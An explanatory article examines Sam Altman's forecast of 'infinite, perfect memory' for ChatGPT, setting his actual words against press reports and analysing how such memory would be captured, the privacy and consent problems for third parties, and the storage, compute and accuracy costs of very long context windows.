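# Sam Altman's forecast of "infinite, perfect memory" for ChatGPT

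## What Altman said, and the terms needed to understand it

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and by December 2025 roughly 800 million people were using it. At first ChatGPT carried nothing over between conversations, so a user who had explained a job or an illness in one chat had to explain it again in the next. Since 2024 OpenAI has added features, which it calls memory, that carry information about a user from one conversation to another. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thinks AI will eventually remember far more than any human assistant could.

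Altman put this most strongly in an interview published on 18 December 2025 by Alex Kantrowitz, a journalist who hosts the Big Technology Podcast. In *Sam Altman on OpenAI's Plan to Win, AI Personalization, Infrastructure Math* (2025), Kantrowitz describes Altman walking into the studio at OpenAI's headquarters that Tuesday, while the company was on alert over a new model from Google. They discussed memory for less than three minutes of the hour-long interview, from 14:28 to 17:14 in the chapter list of Big Technology Podcast's *Sam Altman* (2025).

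Kantrowitz told Altman that he had been planning a trip with ChatGPT for weeks and could continue in a new chat because it already had the details, including the guide he had booked. He asked how good memory could get. Altman answered that "we have no conception" and compared ChatGPT with the best personal assistant in the world, who "can't remember every word you've ever said in your life", can't have read all your emails and documents, and can't watch your work all day and retain every detail. He said that no human has "infinite, perfect memory", but that "AI is definitely gonna be able to do that."

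It is unclear what "that" refers to. Two days later, Kantrowitz's *Seven Big Thoughts on OpenAI's Strategy & Future* (2025) put the sentence directly after the emails and documents. Read that way, it is a fairly modest claim, because software can already read all of someone's email if that person grants it access. In the recording, the sentence comes directly after "infinite, perfect memory", which makes it a much larger claim. Altman probably did not have the difference in mind, but most of what is hard about the forecast is getting from the smaller claim to the larger one.

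Altman said that memory at the time was "very crude, very early", and in its "GPT-2 era". GPT-2 was a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT. At an event held by the venture capital firm Sequoia in May 2025, Altman recalled that OpenAI put GPT-2 out and "not that much had happened", according to the firm's transcript, *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the 'Core AI Subscription'*. The comparison is therefore modest about the state of memory, but it also implies that something like ChatGPT is on its way. The day after Altman compared memory to GPT-2, The Daily AI Show gave much of an episode, *AI Memory Is Still in Its GPT 2 Era* (2025), to the remark. Its hosts debated whether anyone could afford perfect recall and whether a good memory ought to forget some things.

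Altman went on to say that the system would one day remember "every detail of your entire life" and pick up small preferences that the user had never thought to mention. He said this would be "super powerful".

### What the press added

Many people read a different version of the forecast. The Independent's *OpenAI boss Sam Altman predicts next big AI breakthrough* reported that he expected the next big breakthrough towards superhuman AI to come when systems gain infinite, perfect memory, and that OpenAI was working to reach this point in 2026. According to the subheading, he said AI firms may be concentrating on the wrong thing.

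Altman gave no year for his forecast and said it was "still maybe not a 2026 thing". The Independent ended its long quotation at "very crude, very early", shortly before that remark. Anyone who judges the forecast by what happens in 2026 is therefore judging the newspaper's version, which has the date wrong.

Altman did not describe memory as a breakthrough towards superhuman AI. Later in the hour, Kantrowitz asked whether OpenAI had already reached artificial general intelligence, the loose term for AI that matches people across most mental work. Altman said today's models lack an ability toddlers have, which is to fail at a task, work out how to learn it, and get it right the next day. Researchers call this continual learning, in which a model gains lasting new knowledge or skill from experience after its training is over. A system could have a complete record of its user's life and still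 lack this ability. Without mentioning memory, Altman also proposed defining superintelligence as a system that would make a better president or chief executive than any person could, even a person with AI to help.

Altman did not rank memory above reasoning in the interview, though other outlets reported that he did. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Wants to Remember Everything* attributed to him the claim that the next giant jump would come from memory, not smarter thinking, and Telecomlive ran the headline *AI's next frontier is memory, not reasoning, says Sam Altman*. He came closest to this when he said of future models that the main thing consumers want "is not more IQ", but he immediately added that businesses still do want more. He also called GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released the week before, the best reasoning model in the world, and he said twice that AI's use in science excited him most.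 He described memory as "one of the parts of this I'm most excited for".

IBTimes UK also reported that Altman complained that each interaction with a chatbot starts from scratch. Kantrowitz had based his question about his trip on the opposite experience, in which the chatbot remembered earlier interactions.

Kantrowitz also made an addition, though a milder one. In his summary, the chatbot will remember almost everything about us "if we choose". Altman attached no such condition when he talked about memory that day, but he did eight months later in another interview.

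### How a chatbot comes to remember an allergy

Altman's forecast is easier to understand if you know how ChatGPT remembers things. Suppose that in March a user asks for help with a restaurant menu and mentions in passing, "I'm allergic to cashews." In June they open a new chat and ask for a curry recipe, and many curries contain cashews.

ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that reads text and produces more text. The model handles text in units called tokens, each about three quarters of an English word on average. Its context window is the text it can take into account at one time, measured in tokens. The window holds the current conversation, instructions from OpenAI, and whatever else the company's software places there. The remark about cashews was in the window during the March chat, so the model could have taken the allergy into account if the user had asked for a curry then.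 The June chat has a new window that doesn't include the remark.

In training, the model learned a good deal about cashews, including that they thicken a korma and that some people react badly to them. The model weights, the numbers set by training, store this information. The weights are normally the same for every user, and the conversation in March did not change them. So in June the model can explain cashew allergy to anyone who asks, but it has no record that this user has one.

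Retrieval is the usual way around this. Software searches a store outside the model, finds the remark from March and places it in the context window before the model starts to answer. The model then treats it much as if the user had just typed it. Software does this usually without the user noticing, so IBTimes UK was nearly right when it wrote that models do not remember beyond a chat unless someone manually feeds the information back in.

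The search can easily fail. The request in June is about curry and the remark in March came up in a conversation about a menu, so the two may not share any words. If the search misses the remark, the model will suggest cashews as readily as if the user had never mentioned them, even though the remark is still stored. When people say that a chatbot "forgot" something, the search may simply have missed it.

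In December 2025 ChatGPT had two ways of carrying the allergy from March to June. One was saved memories, a feature OpenAI had introduced in 2024 that keeps a list of short notes about the user, such as "is allergic to cashews". The other was the first version of what OpenAI calls dreaming, a background process that turns a user's past chats into an updated memory without the user having to ask ChatGPT to remember anything. Either way, the model in June could well receive a derived memory, meaning a statement that the system had written from the chats, instead of the user's own words. This fell short of remembering every word. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) reported in *Altman要GPT讀懂你的人生* ("Altman Wants GPT to Understand Your Life") that in August 2026 OpenAI was still warning users on its help page that ChatGPT does not retain every detail of every past conversation.

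### The other versions of the forecast

Altman had described a more radical design seven months before he met Kantrowitz. At the Sequoia event in May 2025, someone in the audience asked whether training models further for particular applications was just a band-aid. Altman replied that the "platonic ideal" was "a very tiny reasoning model with a trillion tokens of context". A reasoning model works through a problem in steps before it answers. The context would hold every conversation a person had ever had, every book and email they had read, everything they had looked at, and their data from other services. New material would be added to the end throughout the person's life. "The model never retrains, the weights never customize," he said. Companies would do the same with their own data.

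This design needs neither a list of notes nor a search to handle the allergy. The remark from March is still in the window in June, together with everything else the user has ever said or read. The great advantage is that the system doesn't have to predict in March what will matter in June. However, the model must identify one short sentence among a trillion tokens, or about 750 billion words, as relevant to a curry. Altman said of this design, "We can't get there today," and called everything else a compromise on the ideal. By that standard, both of the memory features that ChatGPT had in December were compromises.

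The May version is also the only one of his forecasts in which he described a mechanism. In December he said what the system would be able to do, but not how it would work. The later versions are mostly about what the system would feel like to use.

In the spring of 2026, Altman said that OpenAI was "no longer that far away" from a model that knows all of a user's context, including the people in their life, and has access to their computer and browser. The AI Corner's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman finally talked. 10 things matter* quotes the remark, which he made while speaking with his colleague Greg Brockman.

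On 1 June 2026 he spoke to CNBC (2026) at the site in Saline, Michigan, where OpenAI was building a vast data center. "Very soon", he said, an AI would be running in the background all the time, "looking at all your information, aware of all your context". He did not say how soon. As an example, he said he cannot read every document and message that people write inside OpenAI, so he misses connections that an AI that had read everything could point out. This benefit is more specific than anything he had offered in December, but it concerns a company's files more than a person's life. He was also making a case for the data center, because the interviewer, David Faber, had asked whether a project costing perhaps $50 billion would pay for itself. An assistant that reads continuously is a very good reason to expect demand for computing power.

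Altman gave the most detailed version in an August 2026 interview with Cory Levy, the founder of Z Fellows. *Next‑gen ChatGPT to constantly watch users' screens, meetings for context-sensitive assistance* (2026), published by the news agency IANS on 19 August, quotes him describing an assistant that "watches every meeting you're in, records every call" and has "the perfect context of your whole life". While the user types a sales email, it might draw on the customer's history to suggest a better line. This time he attached conditions. Users would decide which sources to connect, such as text messages, email or Slack, and the assistant would carry out tasks only when they authorized it.

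Reports disagree about the timing. IANS opened its story by saying that Altman had said such a ChatGPT could appear within six months. On the same day, 林 told readers that Altman had made no such promise. 林 relied on transcripts of three other interviews: the Sequoia talk, the CNBC interview and a 2025 appearance on the New York Times podcast *Hard Fork*. Altman did not say "six months" in those interviews, but the transcripts don't show what he said to Levy. IANS gives the six months only in paraphrase. The words it quotes are "I think we're only one model generation away from this actually being incredibly useful."

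"One model generation" is therefore better attested than "six months", which may be Altman's own figure or an agency's interpretation of what he said. The two forecasts differ in timing because a model generation has no fixed length. Faber had told Altman in June that OpenAI was releasing a major model about every six weeks, and in December Altman had said he did not know when the company would call a model GPT-6. The forecasts also differ in substance, since Altman expected the assistant to be "incredibly useful" after one generation, which is less than perfect memory. If he did say six months, the deadline falls in February 2027.

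A few days later, on 23 August, he gave a long interview to the podcast host David Senra. According to a Chinese summary, Huxiu's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), he said that the main limit on AI products was now that the AI holds too little useful context, and he looked forward to agents that can take in tens of thousands of pages and help with decisions as they arise. This is much closer to "memory, not reasoning" than anything he had told Kantrowitz, although the summary gives at least as much weight to how slowly people, including Altman, change the way they work. At 500 words a page, 50,000 pages come to about 33 million tokens, or one part in 30,000 of the trillion he had wanted in May 2025, so an assistant could change office work while holding far less than a whole life.

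### The claims inside the phrase

"Infinite, perfect memory" combines at least four claims, and the cashew example shows how some could be true without the others.

1. The system records everything. It has the remark from March only because the user typed it into ChatGPT. Had the user told the waiter instead, nothing short of a device listening at the table would have caught it.
2. It keeps everything it records. This is the "infinite" part. A system might process the whole March conversation and store only a note that the user enjoys eating out.
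3. It recalls accurately, which is the "perfect" part. In June it has to find the remark unprompted, and attach it to the right person if the user's daughter also has an allergy. And if the user wrote in May that a doctor had ruled the allergy out, it has to prefer the later message. Keeping everything can make this harder, because the outdated sentence stays in the store beside the correction.
4. The result is a large gain in usefulness. A curry without cashews matters a good deal to this user, but one typed sentence would have secured it. For memory to be "super powerful" it must do things that a short reminder could not, like finding the connections Altman says he misses at work.

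His remark about preferences that people never thought to mention fits none of these. Because nobody stated such a preference, the system has to infer it rather than recall it. A user who asks for three vegetarian recipes in a row may have given up meat, or may be expecting a vegetarian guest.

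## Recording "every detail" of a life

ChatGPT can only remember what it receives, and at first it received only what users chose to type, say or upload. People tend to share only what seems relevant. A user asking about a menu might mention a cashew allergy but not the argument they had in the car on the way to the restaurant. Remembering "every detail of your entire life," as Altman put it, would require what researchers call total capture, which means recording everything a person says, reads, sees and does, whether or not they think it matters.

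Users of an ordinary chatbot decide what to enter, but once they switch on a recorder that captures everything, they have to decide what to keep out, often while they are busy with something else. The benefit is that the recorder captures things nobody would have thought to type.

### Gordon Bell's archive

People wanted this long before there were chatbots. In 1945 the American engineer Vannevar Bush imagined the memex, a desk that would hold all of its owner's books, records and letters on microfilm. Gordon Bell, a computer engineer at Microsoft, came closer than anyone to building one. He began scanning his papers in 1998, and his colleagues Jim Gemmell and Roger Lueder then wrote MyLifeBits, a database for storing and searching his letters, photographs and phone calls, and the web pages he visited. Bell also wore a SenseCam, a small camera that hung around his neck and took pictures automatically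 when its sensors detected a change, such as a change in light.

Abigail Sellen, who also worked at Microsoft, and Steve Whittaker wrote the best-known objection, *Beyond Total Capture* (2010). They argued that researchers had built these archives without a clear idea of what they were for, and that people seldom used them. Even parents often could not find their own digital photos of important family events from little more than a year before.

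Sellen and Whittaker also argued that "memory" covers several activities that need different kinds of help. People recollect experiences, perhaps to work out where they left their keys, and reminisce for pleasure. They also retrieve particular documents or facts, reflect on patterns in their past, and remember intentions, such as buying milk on the way home. A photograph of lunch may help someone recollect that day, but it won't remind them to buy milk. Sellen and Whittaker therefore recommended designing systems for a particular kind of remembering and recording selectively to support it.

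The complaint that nobody uses the archive is weaker now than it was in 2010. Bell had to search his own records, but a language model can search such records and answer in a sentence. The point about different kinds of remembering holds up much better. Altman suggested to Kantrowitz that one of OpenAI's planned devices might sit with you in a meeting and whisper in your ear if you were about to forget to ask a question, which would help you remember an intention. The device would need audio of the meeting and the questions you had planned to ask, but little from the records of the previous forty years.

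### Chats and connected apps

ChatGPT still learns most directly from chats, including spoken ones and attached files. OpenAI has been expanding these inputs. Since 6 October 2026, paying users have been able to upload a recording of a meeting or lecture and get a transcript, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). A temporary chat creates no memories unless the user saves it.

With the user's permission, connected apps let ChatGPT search records that already exist, such as email in Gmail, instead of recording anything new. By the end of October 2026, people could connect Gmail, Google Calendar, iCloud Mail and Calendar, and files in Dropbox and other services. They could also connect health data and, in the United States, bank accounts. On newer Macs, a plugin could read and search the owner's text messages.

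Connecting apps is the easiest way to give ChatGPT information from the years before someone started using it. A user who connects an old email account today can ask about a message from 2015. Connected apps already provide much of what Altman forecast, on the more modest reading, but they don't help with anything the user never wrote down or received in writing.

Users control this access through permissions. On 14 September OpenAI changed the default for new health connections. Unless the user has chosen otherwise, ChatGPT can now consult the data whenever it is relevant, and asks first only for sensitive actions such as emailing a training plan to a running partner. OpenAI justified this by saying that more than 70% of people using the health feature had already chosen to let ChatGPT use the data without asking each time. The rest presumably preferred to be asked, and people with that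 preference now have to find the setting.

Speech is harder to get from other companies' apps, because most conversations leave no file. On 29 September OpenAI released a test version of a Meetings plugin for Pro and Business subscribers on Macs. It takes notes on what people say and saves a summary with a to-do list. It then deletes the audio, so no recording remains if the summary leaves out a remark.

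### Chronicle: pictures of the screen

Much of what people do on a computer never enters a chat or a connected app. OpenAI first tried to capture some of this activity with Atlas, a web browser whose users could let ChatGPT remember details from the pages they visited. In April 2026, the company went beyond the browser with Chronicle, an experimental feature for Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI scheduled Atlas to stop working on 9 August 2026.

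Chronicle took screenshots. The user had to turn it on and grant it macOS permissions for screen recording and accessibility, the system that lets screen readers and similar aids read the contents of other programs. From time to time, Chronicle started a temporary Codex session and gave it selected screenshots, the text in them, timestamps, and file locations. Codex then summarized what the user had been doing, and later sessions could use the summary.

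According to OpenAI's *Chronicle* documentation, the screenshots passed through the company's servers, which did not keep them after processing unless the law required it. Chronicle could capture almost anything on the screen, but while running it deleted screenshots more than six hours old from the Mac. The summaries stayed on the Mac as unencrypted text files.

Only Pro subscribers with Macs could use Chronicle, and at first OpenAI left out the EU, the UK and Switzerland. Windows Report's *Codex App Users in Europe Get Computer Use, Memories, Chrome Extension* (2026) describes its arrival in Europe in June. Neowin's *OpenAI introduces Chronicle for Codex* (2026) compared it to Recall, a Windows feature that takes regular screenshots that users can search later. Privacy and security specialists heavily criticized Recall when Microsoft announced it.

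### Computer History: clicks and keystrokes

On 13 August 2026 OpenAI replaced Chronicle with Computer History, which takes no pictures. *OpenAI launches Computer History in ChatGPT for macOS* (Tarre, 2026) reports that OpenAI rebuilt the system to use fewer tokens and give users more privacy controls.

If a user answers a supplier's email and then corrects a delivery schedule, Computer History logs each action as an event, including the switch to the email program, the click on the message, the words of the reply, and the switch to the spreadsheet. It also logs text that macOS exposes to accessibility software, such as window titles and on-screen text. *Dear diary* (2026), published by the security software vendor Kaspersky, cites a test in which two hours of ordinary use produced around 3,500 events. Because the feature reads text as the user types it, the log may include an angry sentence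 that the user deleted before sending the email.

Periodically, the app sends the accumulated events to OpenAI's servers, where a temporary Codex session condenses them into short summaries. The app saves these on the Mac and shows them in a timeline. Each entry has a title, a summary and the names of the apps involved. If the user later asks ChatGPT to "send a reminder to whoever I was emailing about last week's deliveries", to take Kaspersky's example, software places the relevant summaries in the context window. ChatGPT can also use a summary to find the document or conversation it needs and read the original.

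The event files stay on the Mac for up to 48 hours, in an area set aside for the ChatGPT app. OpenAI says it doesn't train models on its copy, and doesn't keep that copy after processing unless the law requires it to. The summaries stay on the Mac until the user deletes them. Computer History doesn't encrypt them, so other programs running under the same user account may be able to read them.

The memories are stored on the Mac, but when ChatGPT uses a summary to answer a question, the text becomes part of the chat, which OpenAI stores on its servers like any other. OpenAI may also use the chat to improve its models if the user's settings allow it.

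Computer History leaves a good deal out. It doesn't record from the microphone or capture the computer's sound, and it ignores private browsing windows and password fields that show dots. When someone watches a video, it can log the title and description, but not the images. Users can exclude particular apps and websites, such as their bank's or doctor's, or allow only the ones they list, but they have to set this up beforehand.

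At launch, OpenAI offered Computer History to Pro, Business and Enterprise customers outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. A week later, on 20 August, it extended the feature to Pro and Business users in those places, so launch-week reports that Europeans can't use it are out of date. The feature is off by default everywhere, and company administrators must allow it before employees can turn it on. OpenAI's release notes up to 30 October show no further expansion. The feature still needed a Mac and was not part of the Free, Go or Plus plans, so most ChatGPT users could not have turned it on. The cheapest Pro plan cost $100 a month.

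OpenAI tells users in *Using your computer and browser* that Computer History can draw only on the activity it captured, "not everything you have ever done on your computer". OpenAI chose to have it record less of the screen than Chronicle, whose screenshots included charts and photographs. Computer History's event log has only the words around them, though this probably loses little for most office work.

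### The devices OpenAI is building

Computer History does not capture what happens away from the computer. OpenAI is developing its own hardware with Jony Ive, Apple's former head of design. heise online's *OpenAI's AI gadget will arrive in 2027* (2026) reports that Altman and Ive said at an event in November 2025 that they wanted a device that knows everything you have ever thought, read and said. Microphones and cameras could in principle catch much of what a person says and some of what they read, but the device would have to infer their thoughts.

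A month later Altman told Kantrowitz that there would be a small family of devices, and that computers would come to understand "your whole life, your context, everything going on around you", including the people nearby.

OpenAI's first device looks more modest. UC Today's *OpenAI Is Building a Smart Speaker* (2026) describes a portable, screenless speaker with a camera and parts that move on their own. It would have access to its owner's email and sometimes speak without being asked. The camera is meant to gather information about the speaker's users and their surroundings, according to MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI's first gadget is a $300 doughnut-shaped speaker that moves* (August 2026) gives the shape and likely price.

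OpenAI originally meant to ship its first device by the end of 2026. In February it told a court that customers would not receive one before the end of February 2027 (MacRumors, 2026, *OpenAI's Jony Ive-Designed Device Delayed to 2027*). Apple sued OpenAI in July, accusing it of stealing trade secrets. Soon afterwards, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI still planned to show the device in 2026 and release it in 2027 (cited in Mendes, 2026, *OpenAI hardware timeline unchanged after Apple lawsuit*). But in August Apple asked for an injunction, which could delay the launch.

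A speaker carried from room to room at home would pick up a lot of family life but nothing at the office or in a restaurant. A phone would go to those places, and MacRumors' *OpenAI's First Devices* (2026) says one could arrive as soon as 2027. But the hardware doesn't determine how much a device stores. With the same microphones, a speaker could keep only direct requests or a transcript of every conversation in the kitchen.

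### A friend who has not agreed

Suppose someone has a friend over for dinner while an AI assistant records everything through a speaker on the kitchen counter. The friend says she is looking for a new job and hasn't told her manager. To remember every detail of the host's life, the assistant would have to remember this, which is also a detail of the friend's life.

Whether a host's smart speaker can legally record a dinner conversation depends on where the dinner takes place. US federal law generally lets people record conversations they take part in without telling anyone else. That permission probably no longer applies if the host leaves the room and the speaker keeps recording two guests. California requires the consent of everyone in a confidential conversation, and roughly ten other states have similar rules. A conversation in a private kitchen is very likely confidential under California's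 law, while one that people at the next table can overhear may not be. In Germany, recording another person's privately spoken words without authority is a criminal offence.

OpenAI could have the speaker delete the audio and keep only notes, as the Meetings plugin does. That might not satisfy these laws, since they forbid the recording itself. It also wouldn't do much to protect the friend's privacy, because a note that she is secretly looking for a job still reveals her secret and is easier to search than an hour of audio.

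OpenAI answers, as Altman did in August, that users choose what to share. It tells Computer History users to turn the feature off when they communicate with others, unless they have "prior express consent". Leaving the choice to users is reasonable when the secrets are their own, but the friend has made no choice and depends on the host remembering to ask her.

If a host always asks permission to record, the record will have gaps wherever somebody said no, and people are most likely to say no before the conversations that matter most. Recording without asking would produce a fuller record but could create legal problems in California. Keeping only the host's side of the conversation doesn't solve this either, because a reply like "I wouldn't tell your manager yet" reveals most of what the friend said.

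The same difficulty already arises with written messages. If the friend texts her news, ChatGPT can get it from the host's Mac through the messages plugin, or Computer History can pick it up from the screen. Laws about recording speech have little bearing on this, because she sent the host the message herself. But Kaspersky points out that she doesn't know another copy exists, and that setting her messages to disappear may not remove it. On a video call, Computer History normally logs only the window's title, but if the host has live captions on, it can log her words from the screen without using the microphone.

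### A report that nobody read

Even with full permission, a recorder can get a life wrong. Suppose a user opens a colleague's forty-page report on suppliers, and then the phone rings. If the user closes the report twenty minutes later without having read a line, the recorder could still log it as read.

Chronicle could have taken a picture of the first page. Computer History can log the switch to the document, its title and some of its text. Both would show that the report was open, but not that anyone read it. A model can easily lose this distinction when it summarizes the events, because "reviewed the supplier report" is a natural way to describe them. In Kaspersky's sample diary, the user reads the news on two websites and reviews recent updates, though clicks and window titles could not establish either.

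Often this doesn't matter. If the user asks for the report they had open on Tuesday, ChatGPT can find it whether or not they read it. But suppose page 30 warns of a price rise, and the user later asks for a briefing on anything new about their suppliers. An assistant that takes the summary at face value may leave out the price rise as something the user already knows. In a contract dispute, the same summary might seem to show that the user knew about the price rise before signing.

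The summary could instead state that the report was open for twenty minutes. That would be accurate and enough to find the document again, but it wouldn't record what the user had read. Eye tracking would come closer, although people's eyes often move down a page while they think about something else. If the user prints the report and reads all forty pages on the train home, Computer History will have no record of them reading it.

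## How much storage and computing "infinite" memory would need

Even if the recorder works perfectly and everyone in the room has agreed to it, someone has to store the record and a model has to use it. Storing the record of a whole life costs very little, but having a model consider all of it every time it answers a question costs enormously more. Much of the technical difficulty in Altman's forecast comes from this difference.

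### A lifetime in tokens

Speech is the easiest part of a life to count. Someone who says 15,000 words a day, at about 1.3 tokens a word, produces 19,500 tokens a day and about 570 million over 80 years. The trillion tokens of context that Altman wanted in May 2025 would hold roughly 1,750 such lifetimes of speech.

The figure of 15,000 is about right. In 2007 the psychologist Matthias Mehl and colleagues gave college students small recorders that switched on for short stretches of the day, and estimated that they spoke about 16,000 words daily. Critics thought the sample too small and too narrow in age, according to the abstract of *Are women really not more talkative than men?* (2025), which repeated the study. With 2,200 new participants, the average came out at around 12,700 words, as Mehl explains in University of Arizona News' *Are we talking less?*. The drop seems to be real. UMKC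 Language and Cognition Lab's *We are speaking less* (2026) puts it at about 338 fewer words a day with each year from 2005 to 2019. The newer average gives about 480 million tokens in a lifetime and the older one about 600 million. (Both sums assume that a newborn talks as much as an adult.)

People remember much less than this. *MSA* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes an estimate from cognitive science that human memory holds about a billion bits and converts it to 200–300 million tokens. The conversion is rough, but it suggests that an assistant with a transcript of everything its user had ever said would hold more than the user remembers.

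Altman's list included more than speech. If a person hears as much as they say, that adds another 570 million tokens. Forty emails a day of 100 words each, for 50 years, add 95 million. Two hours of reading a day, at 240 words a minute, add 1.1 billion. All the words in this fairly bookish person's life come to about 2.3 billion tokens, less than a quarter of one percent of a trillion.

Video accounts for the rest. Earlier versions of Google's Gemini sampled video at one frame a second and used about 300 tokens for each second of video and sound. At that rate, 80 years of 16-hour days come to about 500 billion tokens. A trillion is therefore a reasonable order of magnitude for a record that includes "everything you've ever looked at", but far more than a record of words alone would need.

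Storing this much data is fairly easy. As plain text, a lifetime of speech is about 2.6 gigabytes, which fits on any phone. One large hard drive could hold a trillion tokens of text, or compressed audio of every waking hour. Video of modest quality would need about 210 terabytes, or roughly ten such drives. If "infinite" only meant never having to delete anything you said or wrote, it would have been affordable years ago.

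### Three places to keep a memory

A system can keep the remark about cashews in the context window, in a store outside the model, or in the model weights.

If the remark is in the window, the model can use it directly and connect it with anything else there. But every question adds to the cost, because the model has to process the window again each time. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens for the company's strongest generally available model, or $0.20 per million for text the system has recently processed and kept ready. If that model could hold 570 million tokens, the first reading would cost about $4,560 and each later question about $114.

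An outside store takes much less computing to use, because retrieval places perhaps a few thousand tokens in the context window, however large the store has become. ChatGPT's saved memories and dreaming also keep their text outside the model. But the search can miss the relevant remark, and some questions have no single passage that answers them. Someone who asks whether their headaches have got worse since they changed jobs may need the assistant to find sixty offhand complaints and put them in order. A search that returns only the ten closest matches leaves out the other fifty, with no sign in the results that they are missing.

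The third option is to train the model further on the user's record, so that it needs neither a search nor a long window. But each user would need their own version of the weights, or at least a small personal add-on, and someone would have to keep training it. Training also blends facts together, so the model might learn only that the user has some kind of nut allergy. It might also lose something it knew before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. If the allergy turns out to be a mistake, nobody can simply delete it, because the weights don't store it as a separate entry.

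Chen and colleagues compare these options in similar terms. They rate further training as highly precise, but rule it out for lifetime memory because of its cost and because the model forgets what it learned earlier. They rate retrieval as able to hold a lifetime of memory, but with only medium precision. They were promoting their own design, which they rate best on every measure, but the trade-off between the older approaches is familiar.

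Altman's ideal, which uses only the window, is the most capable of the three arrangements and by a long way the most demanding.

### The key-value cache

The context window takes a lot of memory because the model stores far more than the text. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and in each layer it computes two lists of numbers for every token: a key, which later tokens can match against, and a value, which carries the information the token passes on. To write a new token, the model uses an operation called attention, which compares the token with the keys of all the earlier tokens and blends their values, giving the best matches the most weight. To avoid recomputing the keys and values at every step, the software keeps them in a key-value cache in the chips' fast memory.

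Its size is easy to work out:

cache per token = layers × values stored per layer × bytes per value

DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model released in the same month as Altman's interview with Kantrowitz, caches 576 numbers per token in each of its 61 layers. At two bytes per number, that is 61 × 576 × 2 = 70,272 bytes per token. A token's text takes four or five bytes, so the cache is about 15,000 times larger than the text.

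For 570 million tokens of speech, the cache would take up 40 terabytes. Nvidia's H200, a data center chip, has 141 gigabytes of fast memory, so one person's cache would need about 284 of them, plus more for the model itself. For a trillion tokens, the cache would take up 70 petabytes and need about 500,000 chips.

DeepSeek had already reduced the memory needed per token. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, stores about 516,000 bytes per token, seven times as much as DeepSeek-V3.2. But even if a newer design needed only a tenth as much as DeepSeek-V3.2, a trillion tokens would still occupy about 50,000 chips for one user. Software can move an idle cache to ordinary disks, which frees the chips while the user is away, but with standard attention the whole cache has to be loaded back before the model can answer.

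Each new token also takes more work to produce as the context grows, because the model has to compare it with everything before it. At a million tokens, the cache of DeepSeek-V3.2 would be 70 gigabytes. An H200 reads about 4.8 terabytes a second, so it would take about 15 milliseconds to read the cache, which it must do for every token it writes. If one chip could somehow read the cache for a lifetime of speech, each token would take over eight seconds, and a short answer of 300 tokens about 40 minutes. Spreading the work across 284 chips would bring the speed back to normal, but would keep all of them busy with one person's question.

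The attention computation needed to first read a text grows with the square of its length, because the model compares each token with all the tokens before it. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives the usual rule that doubling the context takes four times the resources. A text 570 times as long as today's usual window would need about 325,000 times as much attention computation.

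According to Sequoia's transcript of the event where Altman proposed the trillion-token model, he also guessed that some tenfold or hundredfold gains from better algorithms were left, but "not very many". He was talking about AI in general. Going from a million tokens to a trillion at the same cost would take three of the hundredfold gains.

### The largest windows on sale

Most leading models can take at most about a million tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists that size for the previous version. AI Toolbox (2026) gives 1,048,576 tokens for the Gemini 4 models, and *Context window and pricing comparison* gives 1,050,000 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Users often get less than the model can take. In the Gemini app, people without a paid plan get 32,000 tokens, which is less than two days of talking.

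Some smaller companies offer longer windows. The South African start-up Refiant released Protea, with a window of 10 million tokens, in July 2026, according to Gibson (2026) in *SA's Refiant debuts long-context AI models*. Mirendil (2026) gives the same length for its coding model Fern. On 2 December, Subquadratic began selling SubQ Savant, which has a window of 4 million tokens. The next day, 0G Labs released 0GM-2.0, which can draw on up to 120 million tokens, according to Riley (2026) in *0G Labs unveils 0GM-2.0 AI model with 120 times the memory*. That figure is not quite comparable with the others, because the model selects parts of a built-in memory instead of attending to all of it at once.

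| Tokens | Example | Speech, at 15,000 words a day | Video, at 300 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | Gemini app without a paid plan | 1.6 days | 2 minutes |
| 1 million | Most leading models | 51 days | 56 minutes |
| 4 million | SubQ Savant | 7 months | 3.7 hours |
| 10 million | Protea, Fern | 17 months | 9 hours |
| 120 million | 0GM-2.0 | 17 years | 4.6 days |
| 1 trillion | Altman's ideal | 140,000 years | 106 years |

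The largest of these systems can handle at least a fifth of a lifetime of speech, but no system on sale can handle a week of video.

### How accuracy falls as the window fills

These sizes tell a buyer how much text a model accepts. Models often start making mistakes long before they reach the limit.

Google Cloud's *Long context* advertises retrieval above 99% for Gemini. Figures like this usually come from a test in which researchers hide one distinctive sentence in a long text and ask the model to find it, often with a question that repeats some of its words. *NoLiMa*, a 2025 paper by Ali Modarressi and colleagues, made the test harder by removing the shared words. The text might mention that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question would ask who has been to Dresden. At 32,000 tokens, 11 of the 13 models tested scored less than half of what they had scored on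 short texts. GPT-4o, one of the best, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. ChatGPT would need to make a similar connection to link a request for a korma to an old remark about a cashew allergy.

*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 newer models on 6,438 items, at lengths that doubled from 8,000 tokens to a million. The items covered eight abilities, including reasoning, understanding code and answering questions. Extending the range from 128,000 tokens to a million lowered the overall score by 24.3% on average. Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 8.5%, while GLM-4.7 with reasoning turned off lost 60.5%.

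Some of the largest drops are hard to interpret because the researchers cut the middle out of any text too long for a model's window, so models with small windows lost points for material they never received. Gemini 3.1 Pro's window holds a million tokens, so these cuts don't explain why its retrieval score fell from 85.0 to 49.7. Both numbers are averages over all text lengths, so the model averaged only about 45 beyond 128,000 tokens.

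The retrieval test was demanding, since the model had to answer a question about one of eight similar passages in a long conversation. But a record of someone's life would be full of near-duplicates, such as weekly phone calls to their mother, and it would be ordinary to ask "what did she say the time before last?" The same model's ability to learn a task from examples in the window hardly declined, and it scored 98.3 over the full range. So a long window can be very useful for some tasks and still be a poor record of who said what.

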